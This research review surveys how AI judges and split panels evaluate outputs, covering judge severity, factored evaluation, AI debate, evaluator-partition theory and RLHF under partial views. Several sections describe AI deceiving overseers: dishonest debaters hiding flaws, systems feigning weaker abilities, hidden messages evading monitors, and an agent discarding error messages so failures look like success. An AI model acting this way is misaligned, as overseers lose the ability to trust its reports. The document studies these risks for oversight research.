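Model judges differ in severity far more than trained examiners do. *LLM Judges as Raters* had twelve models mark 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies worth up to 1,000 points in total. The models' average totals ranged from 30 points above the human marks to 189 points below. On four sets of English essays, the most and least severe models differed by 15% to 33% of the mark range, compared with about 1% for two trained human markers.

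Splitting the marking among different models should therefore help more than splitting it among examiners. The models' severity had a standard deviation of 64 points. If each model were equally severe on all five competencies, giving each competency to a different model at random would reduce the standard deviation to about 29 points. But the twelve models were on average about 88 points more severe than the human markers, and mixing them would not change that. Splitting the marking among fresh sessions of one model would not reduce its severity.

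Another, simpler remedy for severity is to correct each model's marks by their average difference from human marks. In the study, a correction based on 100 essays reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. Each model's marks still differed from the human marks in their own way on particular essays, and a fixed correction cannot remove those differences.

The same study tested whether scoring each competency in a separate call reduces the halo effect. It estimated the part of each mark not explained by the essay's quality, the model's severity or the competency's difficulty, then measured how strongly these remainders correlated across competencies. Separate calls cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 among six cheaper models, with a reduction in five of the six. This test was exploratory, added after the main study, and measured the halo effect rather than the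 accuracy of the marks.

Judging each criterion in a separate call doesn't seem to make verdicts much more accurate, at least when there are only a few criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* had three inexpensive models judge the same material with separate calls and with all the criteria together. It did this on nine datasets, which gave 27 comparisons. In 16, the accuracy of the two methods was within five percentage points, and seven were inconclusive. The other four showed clear differences. Judging all the criteria together was about six points more accurate for two of the models on essays by learners of English. Separate calls were about five points more accurate in one comparison on long answers to questions and in another on chatbot replies. Separate calls also cost between 1.2 and 1.8 times as much.

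Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, found no benefit either. Twelve models compared pairs of responses in seven languages on five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness. The researchers scored the models' verdicts against human preferences using macro-F1, which has a maximum of 100 and gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts (first response better, second better, or tie). Using a separate call for each criterion lowered the average score by 0.2 points when the models gave only verdicts. When the models also had to write reasons, separate calls lowered every model's score, by 3.0 points on average. The reasons were about twice as long in separate calls but did not match the human reasoning better overall. A single person supplied each human preference and a second person only reviewed it, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements.

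As in Black and Curcin's results, separation reduces the halo effect but leaves the final verdicts about as accurate as before. The main evidence that splitting improves accuracy comes from longer checklists, such as the 116 criteria that Akinwande and colleagues divided into small groups. In older work by Patel and colleagues, six GPT-4o evaluators detected errors in computer programs at a rate up to 62% higher than one evaluator with the same total word allowance. But six sets of comments also give six chances to flag an error, so a fair comparison would need to count false alarms.

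Scoring several criteria together affects the marks, though it does not always make them worse. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), six models scored stories on six criteria and summaries on four. Changing the order of the criteria changed the scores in 58 of 60 tests. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found a similar effect with nine criteria for judging business ventures. Reversing the order shifted all nine scores from GPT-4o, but only five from GPT-5. Newer models may be less sensitive to order. Shuffling the criteria is a simple way to stop the same criterion from always benefiting.

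Separate calls also have a drawback that human examiners mostly avoid. An examiner who marks 300 answers to the same question can remember how they treated a similar mistake. A model that grades each answer independently has no memory of its earlier decisions and cannot notice when it is inconsistent, as *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) points out. Giving it earlier scores could compromise its independence. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested this effect by attaching a randomly chosen score to an answer and presenting it as a previous judge's evaluation. A few marked examples of other answers might be safer than earlier scores for the answer being graded.

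All these tests of separate scoring divide the questions rather than the response. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) come closer to testing evaluators who see only part of the material in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*. They had an AI model answer a question and then revise its answer after reading the opinions of six invented people. Other models rated the revised answer from 1 to 5, once on its own and once with the six opinions beside it. Since the answer was the same, any systematic change in its rating came from the surrounding text.

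To separate this effect from the judges' other habits, they fitted a model in which the rating that judge $j$ gives to answer $i$ depends on

$$\mu_{ij} = \alpha_j(\theta_i-\beta_j)+\gamma_j d_i.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of the answer, $\beta_j$ is the judge's severity, and $\alpha_j$ is how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The last term applies only when the judge can see the opinions. The value of $d_i$ is 1 if all six people were right, −1 if they were all wrong, and 0 if they were evenly split. A positive $\gamma_j$ therefore means the judge gives higher ratings when shown correct opinions and lower ratings when shown wrong ones.

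The surrounding text shifted the judges in opposite directions. On questions that invite common misconceptions, $\gamma_j$ was 0.637 for Mistral-7B, close to zero for Qwen2.5-7B, and negative for the other four judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini. Some of these shifts might therefore cancel by luck in one panel but not in another, whereas hiding the text removes them for every judge.

This is good evidence that nearby text can change the rating of an answer, but it is not quite a test of the halo effect, because the opinions came from other people rather than from other parts of the same response. Also, most of the judges were small models. A change in rating is not necessarily a mistake, because the opinions sometimes contained the correct answer, and $\gamma_j$ does not show whether the rated answer agreed with them.

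Hiding the opinions did not make the judges agree, either. When the four smaller judges rated answers on their own, their agreement was only 0.235 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also struggled to separate answers that Guerra and colleagues knew to be right from those they knew to be wrong, giving them averages of 3.91 and 2.32 out of 5. When the judges could see the correct answer, the averages moved to 4.90 and 1.60. So the judges needed more context, in the form of a reference to check answers against. For the evaluator of the tramadol, the equivalent would be the prescribing rule and the patient's kidney function, without the sentence saying that all doses had already taken kidney function into account.

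## Judging an argument one step at a time

In January 2020, Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an experiment in which people judged claims about film reviews that they had not read. Each judge saw one step of an argument for a claim, with a few short quotations from the review. A fixed rule then combined the judges' verdicts. The experiment is one of the closest tests of this design with human evaluators.

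For each trial, the researchers picked a random film review. An expert read all of it and wrote a *root claim*, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and this opinion counted as the correct answer. The expert then built a *claim tree*, which argued for the root claim even if it was false, using several subclaims and quotations from the review to support each one. A second expert, who had also read the review, added *rebuttal quotes* to undermine each step, for example by showing that a supporting quotation meant something else in context.

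Some judges saw the root claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals. They gave the probability that the root claim was true, assuming that all the subclaims were. Others saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and gave the probability that the subclaim was true. No judge saw the review or any step but their own. Ought called this *factored evaluation*.

Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw the root claim alone. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. Depth 2 added the subclaims, which gave an average of 4.2 steps per tree.

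The judges had partial views, but two people with full views chose what the judges saw. In the treatment plan, the equivalent of a rebuttal quote would be the kidney result, attached to the tramadol prescription by a second doctor who had read all thirteen parts. The experiment therefore shows how well judges use carefully chosen fragments. They would probably do worse with fragments from a response split by page.

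### A promising but fragile result

At least four people judged each step. The researchers chose a percentile and a threshold, and a step failed if that percentile of the judges' answers was below the threshold. If four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails at any threshold above that. A lower percentile gives more weight to the most sceptical judges. Under the weakest-link rule, one failed step failed the whole tree.

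The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. The researchers collected 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the root claim did no better than chance. Their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. Any success with the trees must therefore have come from the arguments and quotations.

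For each depth, the researchers looked for the percentile and threshold that let the panel accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. *Precision* is the share of accepted claims that were true, *recall* is the share of true claims that the panel accepted, and *accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that were correct. The last three rows of the table show results for the depth-2 trees at other settings.

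| Version | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Depth 0, fitted | 72 | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1, fitted | 30 | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2, fitted | 1 | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Depth 2 | 1 | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Depth 2 | 25 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Depth 2 | 50 | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The precision of 0.91 is based on only 11 accepted claims, 10 of which were true. Accepting one more false claim would have lowered it to 0.83. The accuracy of 0.69 means that 34 of 49 verdicts were correct, whereas rejecting every claim would have given 25 correct verdicts. The researchers also chose these settings after seeing the data, and this fitting alone raised accuracy to 0.55 at depth 0, where the judges had no evidence.

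The best setting uses the 1st percentile, which is almost exactly the lowest answer when a step has seven or eight judges. A depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments, so one very low answer from any judge on any step could cause the whole tree to be rejected. If each judge independently gave such an answer by mistake only 2.7% of the time, 42% of sound trees would be accepted, which matches the recall in the experiment. With twice as many judges, about 17% would be accepted. The fitted setting therefore depends on how many people happened to judge each step, and another evaluation could not simply copy it.

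A less extreme percentile would have avoided this problem if the judges had agreed more. Their answers to the same step varied widely, and on most steps the average was above 50%, even for claims that the experts considered false. Still, at the 25th percentile, nine of the trees for false claims had a step below 25%, compared with only one of the trees for true claims. Ought concluded that factored evaluation could identify some bad arguments but was brittle, even for arguments with at most a few steps.

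### Why the judges went wrong

Ought studied the errors using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. At this setting the panel rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. Ought counted nine false claims that the panel accepted, although the precision of 0.60 implies eight.

One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Someone who reads only these may well picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, and other remarks in the review made this clear, including one that a member of the group had finished college. Ought describes such cases in terms of probability. Let $S$ be the claim, $q$ the quotation and $t$ the full text. Then

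$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1.$$

A rebuttal could quote the missing context, but rebuttals were limited to 200 characters, and no passage that short supplied enough of it. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough. In other cases the relevant context was spread across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, so the judge would have needed to read most of it.

Missing evidence was even harder to expose. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims described the film's politics, its reception, and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. None showed that the reviewer was glad about the politics in particular, though together they looked convincing. The reviewer was in fact pleased that the film's artistic treatment of history would reach people.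 The second expert could see the gap but could not point it out, because the review contained no sentence like "I am not talking about the politics". Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false positives.

True claims failed for a related reason when the review supported them only indirectly. One critic praised a film through a long account of the small cruelties that a woman called Ruth puts up with until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole was positive, but no single sentence conveyed much about the film's quality. A doctor's overall sense of a treatment plan could be lost in the same way.

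Several of these problems come from how the experiment was run rather than from the method. Mistakes by the experts, such as vague root claims or badly chosen quotations, contributed to 8 of the 12 false negatives, and better quality control could remove many of them. Rebuttals could also include explanations. A sentence saying that the activists are adults, one of them a college graduate, would have fixed the first example. Someone would then have to check that sentence, but it is an ordinary factual claim with its own evidence.

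Other flaws make the results hard to generalise. The same Ought employees wrote both the root claims and the arguments for them. They knew the aims of the experiment and were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. Some participants judged several steps of one tree, although the researchers tried to avoid this and excluded anyone who said it had affected them. Depth-2 judges could also see up to 600 characters on the top step, compared with 400 at depth 1, but depth 2 still was not clearly better. Most importantly for the question of splitting, no group of ordinary judges read the whole review, so the experiment can't show whether the fragments made people more or less accurate than the full text would have.

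Better procedures would not remove the dependence on context. If the meaning of a quotation depends on remarks scattered throughout a text, somebody has to read the text to find them. Some checks are easier to divide than others. Several readers can check a claim that a review never mentions a character's age by each searching one page. But if the sentences of a paragraph go to different people, they may all miss its tone.

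### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Ought hoped that larger trees would capture more of these subtleties, but larger trees may have too many steps for anyone to check. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found this problem in experiments on AI debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human picks the winner. People played the debaters and argued about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often make an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was.

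Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is vastly harder. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one of these statements must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. Splitting each range into smaller ranges only produces more steps, nearly all of them true. A judge who checks a few at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

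Barnes and Christiano also give a way to defend wrong answers outside mathematics. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim implies the answer, and repeats the process many times. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, ten of them have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of all being true. The debater will almost certainly have collected some false assumptions without knowing which they are, and these make the wrong answer easy to defend.

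Unlike the tramadol mistake, in which each part is fine by itself, this *obfuscated argument* has at least one false step, and a judge who examined that step closely enough might notice. A panel with a reader for every step might therefore catch the error, but Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who has the resources to check every step has little need for a debate. The danger is greatest when a response has far more steps than readers, as the record of an AI agent's actions easily could.

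Even a full set of readers might not be precise enough. In two of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano expanded, the debaters' largest disagreement at the final steps was about 100% versus 96%. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. The people who judged film reviews disagreed by far more than a few percentage points.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to stop such arguments from winning even if no one finds the flaw. One AI system, the *prover*, divides a claim into subclaims. A second, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge. The prover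 gains only by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and gains more if the errors are large.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims and can tell that one is false but not which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that subclaim the same way, the next error is about 1 point. So the prover gains very little by hiding the flaw from everyone. The estimator only has to give probabilities that reflect its uncertainty about where the flaw is, whereas the judges in the film-review experiment had to find the weak step.

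The drawback is that an honest prover can lose too, if the argument depends delicately on every subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number $\rho$. A step of an argument is *$\rho$-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong,

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \leq \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

For example, suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug support it, and two thirds of them do. To reverse the majority, a quarter of the supporting studies must be wrong. If a random quarter are wrong, then $\varepsilon = 1/4$ and the conclusion changes every time, so $\rho = 4$. But if the conclusion requires all of $q$ subclaims to be true, a single random error reverses it, so $\varepsilon = 1/q$ and $\rho = q$.

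The protocol guarantees a correct, knowledgeable prover an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ after $d$ levels of splitting if the argument is stable. A prover who is often wrong receives less on average, even if the argument is unstable. Instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because the protocol rejects some true claims but does not reward false ones. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per step, which is about a billion when $q = 10$.

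*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that is not restricted to averages. The first debater states which subclaims are true, and the second either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors or picks a subclaim to challenge. If the first debater says that 50 out of 99 papers support a claim, the second can object that one bad paper would overturn the majority and that finding it might mean checking all 50. If the first debater says that two thirds of the papers support the claim, they don't all need to be checked. If a majority does not in fact support the claim, at least a quarter of the papers said to support it must not, so a random choice among them has at least a one in four chance of picking one of these.

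Over three levels, the chance of reaching a false statement is at least $(1/4)^3$, or 1 in 64. Repeating the debate a few hundred times would almost certainly expose the lie, whereas a complete tree with 99 branches at each level would have 970,299 endpoints. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer than about $\rho^d$ queries if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

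These are mathematical results, not experiments, but they are discouraging for evaluations in which a single fault invalidates the whole response. "Every dose in this plan is safe" requires every subclaim to be true, so $\rho = q$ and the protocols take no less work than checking everything. To reduce that work, a prover would have to find a more robust argument, for instance one with several independent checks of each dose. The human also sees only the last subclaim, while both AI systems follow the whole debate, so a misleading passage is hidden from the human but not from the estimator.

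### Models that check one piece at a time

Some AI systems check a response one step at a time without hiding the earlier steps. In a typical example, *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, describes a verifier that judges each step of a solution given the problem and all the earlier steps, and rejects the solution if any step is wrong. By the last step, the verifier has the full solution. Judging one step at a time focuses the verifier's attention but does not protect it from anything misleading in the earlier steps.

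*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that hides most of the solution from the model checking each step. The model first identifies the step's *premises*, the earlier steps it depends on. It then checks the step's mathematics in isolation and its logic with only the premises in view. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o labelled 79.8% of steps correctly this way, up from 68.5% when it could see everything up to that step.

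Some of that gain came from a program rather than from hiding text. The study distinguished steps that are wrong in themselves from valid steps that rest on an earlier mistake (inherited errors), like the student's correct use of a wrong speed. When GPT-4o had the full context, it had to recognise both kinds itself. In the new method, the program found the inherited errors by following the links between steps. On incorrect solutions, the new method raised GPT-4o's accuracy on inherited errors from 13% to 45%, but its accuracy on steps that were wrong in themselves rose only from 48% to 55%.

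Hiding the context also made the models more likely to find fault with correct work. On fully correct solutions to the same school problems, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell from 92% to 65%. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall in this way on those problems, but it dropped by 7 to 9 points on the three other sets. These are older models, and the "correct" labels came from another model, o1-preview. When the researchers checked 71 of its error labels by hand, they disagreed with five. As in the film-review experiment, something that could see more than the evaluator had to choose the context. The stronger models found at least nine in ten of the premises in most tests, but the dependencies between steps are unusually clear in solutions to mathematics problems.

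An evaluator can also see the evidence but not the response. In *MARCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model write an answer from a set of documents and a second turn its claims into questions. A third copy answered those questions from the documents without seeing the original answer. If any of its answers didn't match the original claims, the whole response failed, and the researchers used this pass-or-fail result to train the model. The share of its responses that agreed with their sources rose from 55% to 75% on average across four tests.

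For the treatment plan, a checker of this kind could read the patient's records and work out a suitable tramadol dose without seeing the sentence about kidney function. That is close to ideal, but only if the question asks about the dose for this patient. The main experiments included no checker that could read the response, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from hiding it. A single checker also answered all the questions together, so the method hides the response but doesn't divide the work among evaluators.

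The loss of context is clearest in fact-checking. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had small open models divide a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence on each separately. If a claim says that a factory closed in 2019 because of a fire, one document might confirm the closure and another might describe a fire at a different time. Each part then has support, but the claim may still be false. In ten of twelve comparisons across four datasets and three models, this method was less accurate than asking about the whole claim. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%.

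Dey and Collomosse then had the models compare the evidence they had found with the full claim before giving a final verdict, which recovered 53.2% of the lost accuracy. On one dataset, division lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 16 points, but the share of its "supported" verdicts for which the cited text implied the claim rose from 30% to 73%. Some of that rise could come from the model accepting fewer claims.

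Checking against the full claim does not help if the evidence is misleading out of context. Dey and Collomosse call a passage an *undercutter* if it appears to support the claim but the surrounding text defeats that support. They do not expect their method to solve this, so the problem of the supposed high-school activists remains unsolved for model judges too.

An evaluator may not notice that context is missing. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a statement about a John Smith's view of government regulations, taken from a passage about one particular field. The statement looks complete on its own, so a fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation in AI or healthcare and mark it false, although nothing contradicts the original passage. The paper therefore proposes testing for missing context by restoring it and checking whether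 the verdict changes. Anyone who splits responses among evaluators could run the same test on a sample of parts, giving some evaluators the part alone and others the part with its surrounding text. When the two groups disagree, someone still has to find out which is right, because the surrounding text may have supplied a necessary fact or merely a persuasive sentence.

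## Faults that no single part contains, and how overlapping views recover some of them

However careful they are, an evaluator who has part 11 of the treatment plan but not part 4 cannot find the tramadol mistake.

In its strictest form, this limit applies to a whole panel. Write $V_i(r)$ for what evaluator $i$ sees of response $r$. Suppose that $r$ is sound, $r'$ is faulty, and

$$V_i(r) = V_i(r') \quad\text{for every } i.$$

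Each evaluator then gives the same verdict on both responses, and so does the panel, because the aggregation rule uses only those verdicts. Better evaluators, a larger panel with the same views, or a better aggregation rule would not help.

This happens less often than one might expect, because if the views together contain every part, two different responses must differ in at least one part, and whoever holds that part sees the difference. The strict limit therefore applies only to information that is in nobody's view, which could be a part nobody received or the order of the parts. Suppose one evaluator sees the step "checked for penicillin allergy" from an AI agent's record, and another sees "gave penicillin". If neither step has a number or a time, the evaluators see the same thing whether the agent checked before or after giving the drug. Numbering the steps before dividing them would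 preserve the order, although somebody would still have to compare the numbers.

### Two facts that each look innocent

The strict limit does not apply to the treatment plan, because the evaluator of part 4 sees a clearance of 24 rather than 52, but the panel still misses the fault.

A simplified version shows how complete the problem can be. Let $a=1$ if the patient's clearance is below 30 mL/min, and $a=0$ otherwise. Let $b=1$ if the plan prescribes a reduced dose, and $b=0$ if it prescribes the ordinary one. The plan is sound when the two bits match. Suppose that sound plans are equally often $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and that faulty plans are equally often $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Then

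$$P(b=1 \mid \text{sound}) = P(b=1 \mid \text{faulty}) = \tfrac12,$$

and the same holds for $a$. An evaluator who sees only the dose learns nothing about whether the plan is faulty, and neither does one who sees only the clearance. Anyone who sees both knows immediately.

The two evaluators could still expose the fault if they reported what they saw and the integrator compared the reports. If they can send only a pass or a fail, they have to agree on a convention beforehand. For example, the first could fail every plan with low clearance and the second every plan with a reduced dose. Under the weakest-link rule, this panel would never accept a faulty plan, but it would also reject every sound plan for a patient with poor kidney function.

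Real plans are rarely so evenly balanced, which gives each evaluator a little information. Suppose 30% of patients have low clearance, and the AI system prescribes the ordinary dose to one in ten of them by mistake. Then 3% of all plans are faulty. Ordinary doses appear in 73% of plans, so an evaluator who sees one can raise their estimate of the chance of a fault from 3% to about 4%. That is hardly a reason to reject the plan, since an evaluator who rejected every ordinary dose would reject 70 sound plans for every three faulty ones.

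A fault can also involve more than two parts. Suppose parts 6, 9 and 13 each prescribe 1.5 grams of paracetamol a day, for different reasons. Any two add up to 3 grams, which is within the usual adult limit of 4, but all three add up to 4.5. An evaluator who sees only two of these parts has no more reason to object than an evaluator who sees one.

### What a group of evaluators could tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) develops this kind of argument into a general theory of evaluation. The theory describes an evaluator by the differences they can see. Two responses are in the same *cell* if the evaluator cannot tell them apart. The cells form a *partition* of all possible responses, since each response belongs to exactly one cell. Anything the evaluator computes from what they see, including a verdict, must be the same for every response in a cell.

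An evaluator who sees only the dose can sort the two-bit plans into two cells, $\{(0,0), (1,0)\}$ and $\{(0,1), (1,1)\}$. Each cell contains one sound plan and one faulty plan, so no verdict based only on the dose can separate them.

Mahran describes a group of evaluators by the *join* of their partitions. Two responses share a cell of the join only if every evaluator puts them in the same cell. In one of Mahran's examples, one judge sees only the final digit of a worked solution, and another checks only whether the reasoning is valid. The first judge's partition has ten cells and the second's has two. Their join has twenty, one for every combination, so together the judges can sort solutions more finely than either could alone.

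The join describes what the evaluators could distinguish if they pooled everything they saw. A panel that exchanges only passes and fails may distinguish far less. The four evaluators of the treatment plan read all thirteen parts between them, so their join distinguishes every possible plan from every other, but they still approve the tramadol.

This also limits how well Mahran's rule for adding evaluators accounts for overlap. By that rule, a new evaluator makes the group more discerning only if they can separate two responses that nobody else can. Once every part has a reader, an evaluator who receives parts 4 and 11 together adds nothing to the join, although they may be the only person able to find the fault. Overlapping views help because they give individual evaluators finer partitions, even when the join stays the same.

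Another of Mahran's results, about hidden messages, also applies to the two-bit plans and suggests a way to find some faults without showing any evaluator more of each response. A monitor that reads one output at a time cannot detect a systematic change to a system's outputs if every cell still appears as often as before. Swapping the two doses leaves these frequencies unchanged for an evaluator who sees only doses. But if a change moves any output to a different cell, some other mix of outputs will reveal it. A hospital could therefore ask the system for twenty plans for patients who all have a clearance below 30, and tell the evaluator that they do. Even one ordinary dose would then stand out. Whoever designs the test must already suspect that kidney function matters, because the choice of patients in effect supplies the missing part.

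### Concealment and sources outside the response

Mahran also proves that a system able to draw every distinction a weaker system draws could imitate the weaker one exactly, in which case no evaluator who reads only behaviour could tell them apart. In the worked-solutions example, suppose a system can recognise flawed reasoning but pretends it can't. A judge who reads both the reasoning and the answer will see it fail on the flawed solutions, but an honest system that lacks the ability would fail in the same way. Better evaluators can let a system demonstrate more abilities, but they can't prove that it has no others.

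Mahran's result about independent sources is more useful for a response that contains a fault. Suppose an evaluator checks several sources of information for consistency, and a system controls one of them. The system can make the evaluator mistake one situation for another only if all the other sources look the same in both. Any other false report is inconsistent with the other sources.

The thirteen parts of the treatment plan all come from one AI system, so they count as a single controlled source. If the system wrote a clearance of 52 in part 4 when the laboratory had measured 24, parts 4 and 11 would agree, and no arrangement of overlapping views could expose the error, but an evaluator with the laboratory's own record could. Overlap lets evaluators find contradictions within a response, but they need evidence from outside it to detect a consistent falsehood. The result also assumes that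 the system cannot influence the other sources, which would be false if it could edit the patient's record.

The theory assumes that an evaluator can either always or never see a difference, whereas real evaluators notice some differences only some of the time. The proofs about imitation show only that imitation is possible. A real system would have to work out how to imitate and have some reason to try.

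### How training can exploit what evaluators do not see

Developers often use evaluators' verdicts to train a system as well as to judge it. Gaps in the evaluators' views then affect what the system learns. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and training makes the preferred behaviour more common.

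Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$, such as everything an AI agent did during a task. Let $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ be the value an evaluator expects it to have, given what they can see and what they believe about the rest. A *policy* $\pi$ is the system's way of choosing actions. Its average true value is $J(\pi)$, and the average value the evaluator expects is $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$. Training that ignores the gaps in the evaluator's view optimizes $J_{\text{obs}}$.

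The evaluator can err in two directions. The overestimation error and the underestimation error are

$$E^+(s)=\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)), \qquad E^-(s)=\max(0,\,G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)),$$

and $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ are their averages under a policy. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparison with a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the system looks better than the reference policy, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
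- *Overjustification*: the evaluator underestimates the system less than the reference policy, but the system's true performance is worse. It has paid too much to make a good impression.

Their theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy with the highest true value and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ one that looks best to the evaluator. If $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ does not have the highest true value and $\pi^*$ does not look best to the evaluator, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

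The proof is short. For any sequence, $E^+(s)-E^-(s)=G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)$, because at most one of the errors is above zero. Taking averages gives

$$\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi).$$

The trained policy looks better than $\pi^*$ but is truly worse, so its right-hand side is larger. Its left-hand side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation in a policy that looks better is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation in a policy that is worse is called overjustification.

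In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that depends on them. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace. A visible failure is worth 5 points less than never trying, and a hidden failure is worth $5+h$ points less, where $h$ is the extra penalty for hiding it. When the log does not mention CUDA, the evaluator believes with probability $p$ that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise that it never tried. The silent log therefore costs the agent $p(5+h)$ points in the evaluator's eyes. Hiding a failure looks better than showing it whenever

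$$p < \frac{5}{5+h}.$$

If $h=1$, the limit is about 83%, so an evaluator who is 80% sure that the agent hid a failure would still reward it for doing so.

More suspicion doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, stopping looks 5.4 points worse than it is, while even an attempt that fails openly loses only 5 points. Training then favours the attempt even though it usually fails, which is an example of overjustification. Lang and colleagues trained a simple simulated agent in this situation, and it did make the attempt.

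Something similar could happen to a panel that divides the treatment plan. If the evaluator of part 11 trusts any ordinary dose, training gives the system no reward for checking kidney function. If the evaluator instead fails every dose that has no evidence beside it, the system may learn to order another blood test just to have a result to put in part 11.

The theorem covers one evaluator, but the algebra works for any score, including the combined score of a panel or the score of an evaluator who sees everything and judges it badly. So the theorem does not prove that partial views are worse than full ones. It shows what form the damage takes, but not its size, when training reaches the policy that looks best but isn't the best. An evaluation that has no influence on training avoids this problem.

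### Replies and extensions since 2024

Training could take account of what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their installation examples where ordinary training had failed. It produced the best policy in three, although they attribute one to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discards error messages, so the evaluator's feedback could not show which method they would prefer if they knew which one the agent had used.

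Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the idea more realistic by describing beliefs in terms of a limited set of features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball, since nobody forms beliefs about every event in a long record. In an older experiment they discuss, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes rewarded it for being in front of the ball because that looked like grasping. If the training process took account of what the evaluators believed, it could credit the reward to grasping. Lang and Forré prove that what an evaluator values can be identified from the feedback if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. Their work is theoretical, and using it would still require finding out what real evaluators believe.

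*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that an assistant with exactly the same goals as its user can still have reasons to limit what the user sees. One such reason arises when the user makes more mistakes with complete information than with less. This is close to the main argument for giving evaluators partial views, except that the assistant chooses what to leave out, while on a panel the organiser should make that choice.

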